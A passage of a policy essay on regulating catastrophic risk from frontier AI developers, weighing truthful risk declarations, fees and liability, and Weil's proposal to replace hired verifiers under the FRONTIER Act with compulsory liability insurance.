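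Even with these weaknesses, the plan would let a regulator use one figure for licences and another for the fee and liability. The regulator should avoid penalising developers for disagreeing with the forecasters. Suppose the quadratic pair has a fee scale of $1 trillion, and the regulator adds a penalty of $1 trillion times half the squared gap between the declaration and the forecast. A developer with a true probability of 2% and an outside forecast of 0.5% would then declare 1.25%. The penalty would remove much of the private information that the declaration was meant to reveal. Giving forecasters access to internal notes could have the same effect, because a developer might stop writing down what it believed.

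### Insurers instead of hired auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risk. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that verifiers who depend on developers for repeat business will tend to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but to recognise leniency it would need much of the expertise it was relying on verifiers to provide. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits after a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct.

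Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would have reason to assess the developer carefully and keep monitoring it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add this requirement.

The argument is convincing for accidents that insurers can afford. Weil concedes that the premium would be a poor measure of the risk of extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in one has no more reason than a hired auditor to price it correctly. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. But an insurer's probability would be just as hard to prove false in court as a developer's. Giving the insurer its own truthful schedule would be simpler.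 The insurer would owe more after a catastrophe if it had stated a low probability, up to the limit of what it could pay.

For larger disasters, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American law does for nuclear reactors. This would also help when nobody could tell whose model was responsible. If a developer's share didn't depend on its declaration, the share wouldn't give a solvent developer a reason to lie, but it would use up assets needed to pay the scheduled liability. It also wouldn't raise enough for the worst cases. Five developers with $40 billion each could pay $200 billion, which is 1.25% of the $16 trillion that Weil cites as the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Weil accepts that government would have to cover some of the rest, and that some losses would be beyond compensation.

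Compulsory insurance could also distort the declaration. If an insurer provided $10 billion of cover and charged the declared probability times that amount, each percentage point declared would add $100 million to the premium as well as $100 million to the fee. The developer would therefore declare half its true probability. To avoid this, the insurer should assess the risk itself without seeing the declaration. The policy should also exclude the part of the liability that depends on the declaration, because otherwise the insurer's price would determine what the developer declares.
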